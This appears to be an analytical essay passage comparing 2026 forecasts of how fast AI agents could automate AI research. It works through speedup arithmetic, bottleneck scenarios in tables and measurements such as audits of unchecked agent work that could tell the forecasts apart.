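Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers themselves must have become much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. Progress comes from training compute and better methods, and AI speeds up only the methods. If the two used to contribute equally, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments.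 If these matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to go nine times (3²) as fast. Cotra also allows for ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report.

Self-reports of this kind have been far too high before. Kwa estimated that Anthropic's gain in the second quarter of 2026 was about 2.5 times. By the same arithmetic, methods would improve 1.6 times as fast and overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast, at the low end of what METR considers plausible. The gain may have grown by October, but the comparison shows that the estimate of progress depends heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

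### How views on bottlenecks change the dates

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, had earlier expected this to take most of a decade. Patel changed the forecast mainly because AI so quickly came to solve hard mathematical problems whose answers can be checked. Patel thinks AI research is similar, because developers can measure directly whether a new method makes a model better. Patel also cites Anthropic's figures, according to which Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

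One reader objected that somebody first has to define a good measure of improvement. In reply, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) lists several existing ones, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These would detect many improvements. But recent models did badly when METR had them design new tests, so people may have to keep designing them.

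Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Erdil puts the chance of a runaway acceleration within three years at 10% to 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI can keep speeding up research with a fixed supply of computing and data.

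Erdil's bottleneck is computing and data, and Frey's is human checking, but either can move a date by years. Suppose expert-level AI is ten years of research away at the old pace, and agents do research work ten times as fast as people:

| What limits research | Speed of research | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 10 times | 1 year |
| People still do a fifth of the work, such as checking, at the old speed | 3.6 times | 2.8 years |
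| Computing matters as much as research work and doesn't speed up | 3.2 times | 3.2 years |
| Both of these limits | 1.9 times | 5.3 years |
| Computing alone sets the pace | No faster | 10 years |

Counting from the end of 2026, the table's dates range from late 2027 to late 2036, even though every row assumes the same agents. The table doesn't account for further improvement in the agents, which Patel expects to shorten the wait, or for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would lengthen it.

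Patel and Erdil also mainly forecast what AI will be able to do. Firms may take longer to hand over the work, especially when they must wait years to learn whether an agent's decisions were good. Patel accepts that current models are still worse than people at almost everything.

### Observations that would separate the forecasts

Over the next few years, the forecasts predict different combinations of results:

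| Measurement | Threshold | Scarce checking | Unchecked use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption after agents improve | Jumps where they have become reliable | Rises slowly | Jumps even where errors are hard to see |
| Human checking time per task | Falls | Stays high | Falls |
| Errors in random audits of unchecked work | Few | Little unchecked work to audit | Many |
| Effect of making firms pay for more of the harm | Small | Small | More checking and slower deployment |

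Data on adoption and checking time can show that checking is scarce, but they look much the same whether firms have stopped checking because agents are reliable or because the harm from errors falls on others. Random audits could distinguish these explanations. If a change in liability law took effect in some places before others, researchers could also distinguish them by comparing how much firms checked in each place.

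Counts of reported errors are a poor substitute for audits while use of agents is growing quickly. If agents' work doubles every year and errors take two years to surface, the errors reported this year come from a quarter as much work as agents do now. Dividing those errors by this year's output would give a quarter of the true error rate. To avoid this, firms would have to record which work agents did, when, and whether a person checked it, then match each error to the work that caused it.
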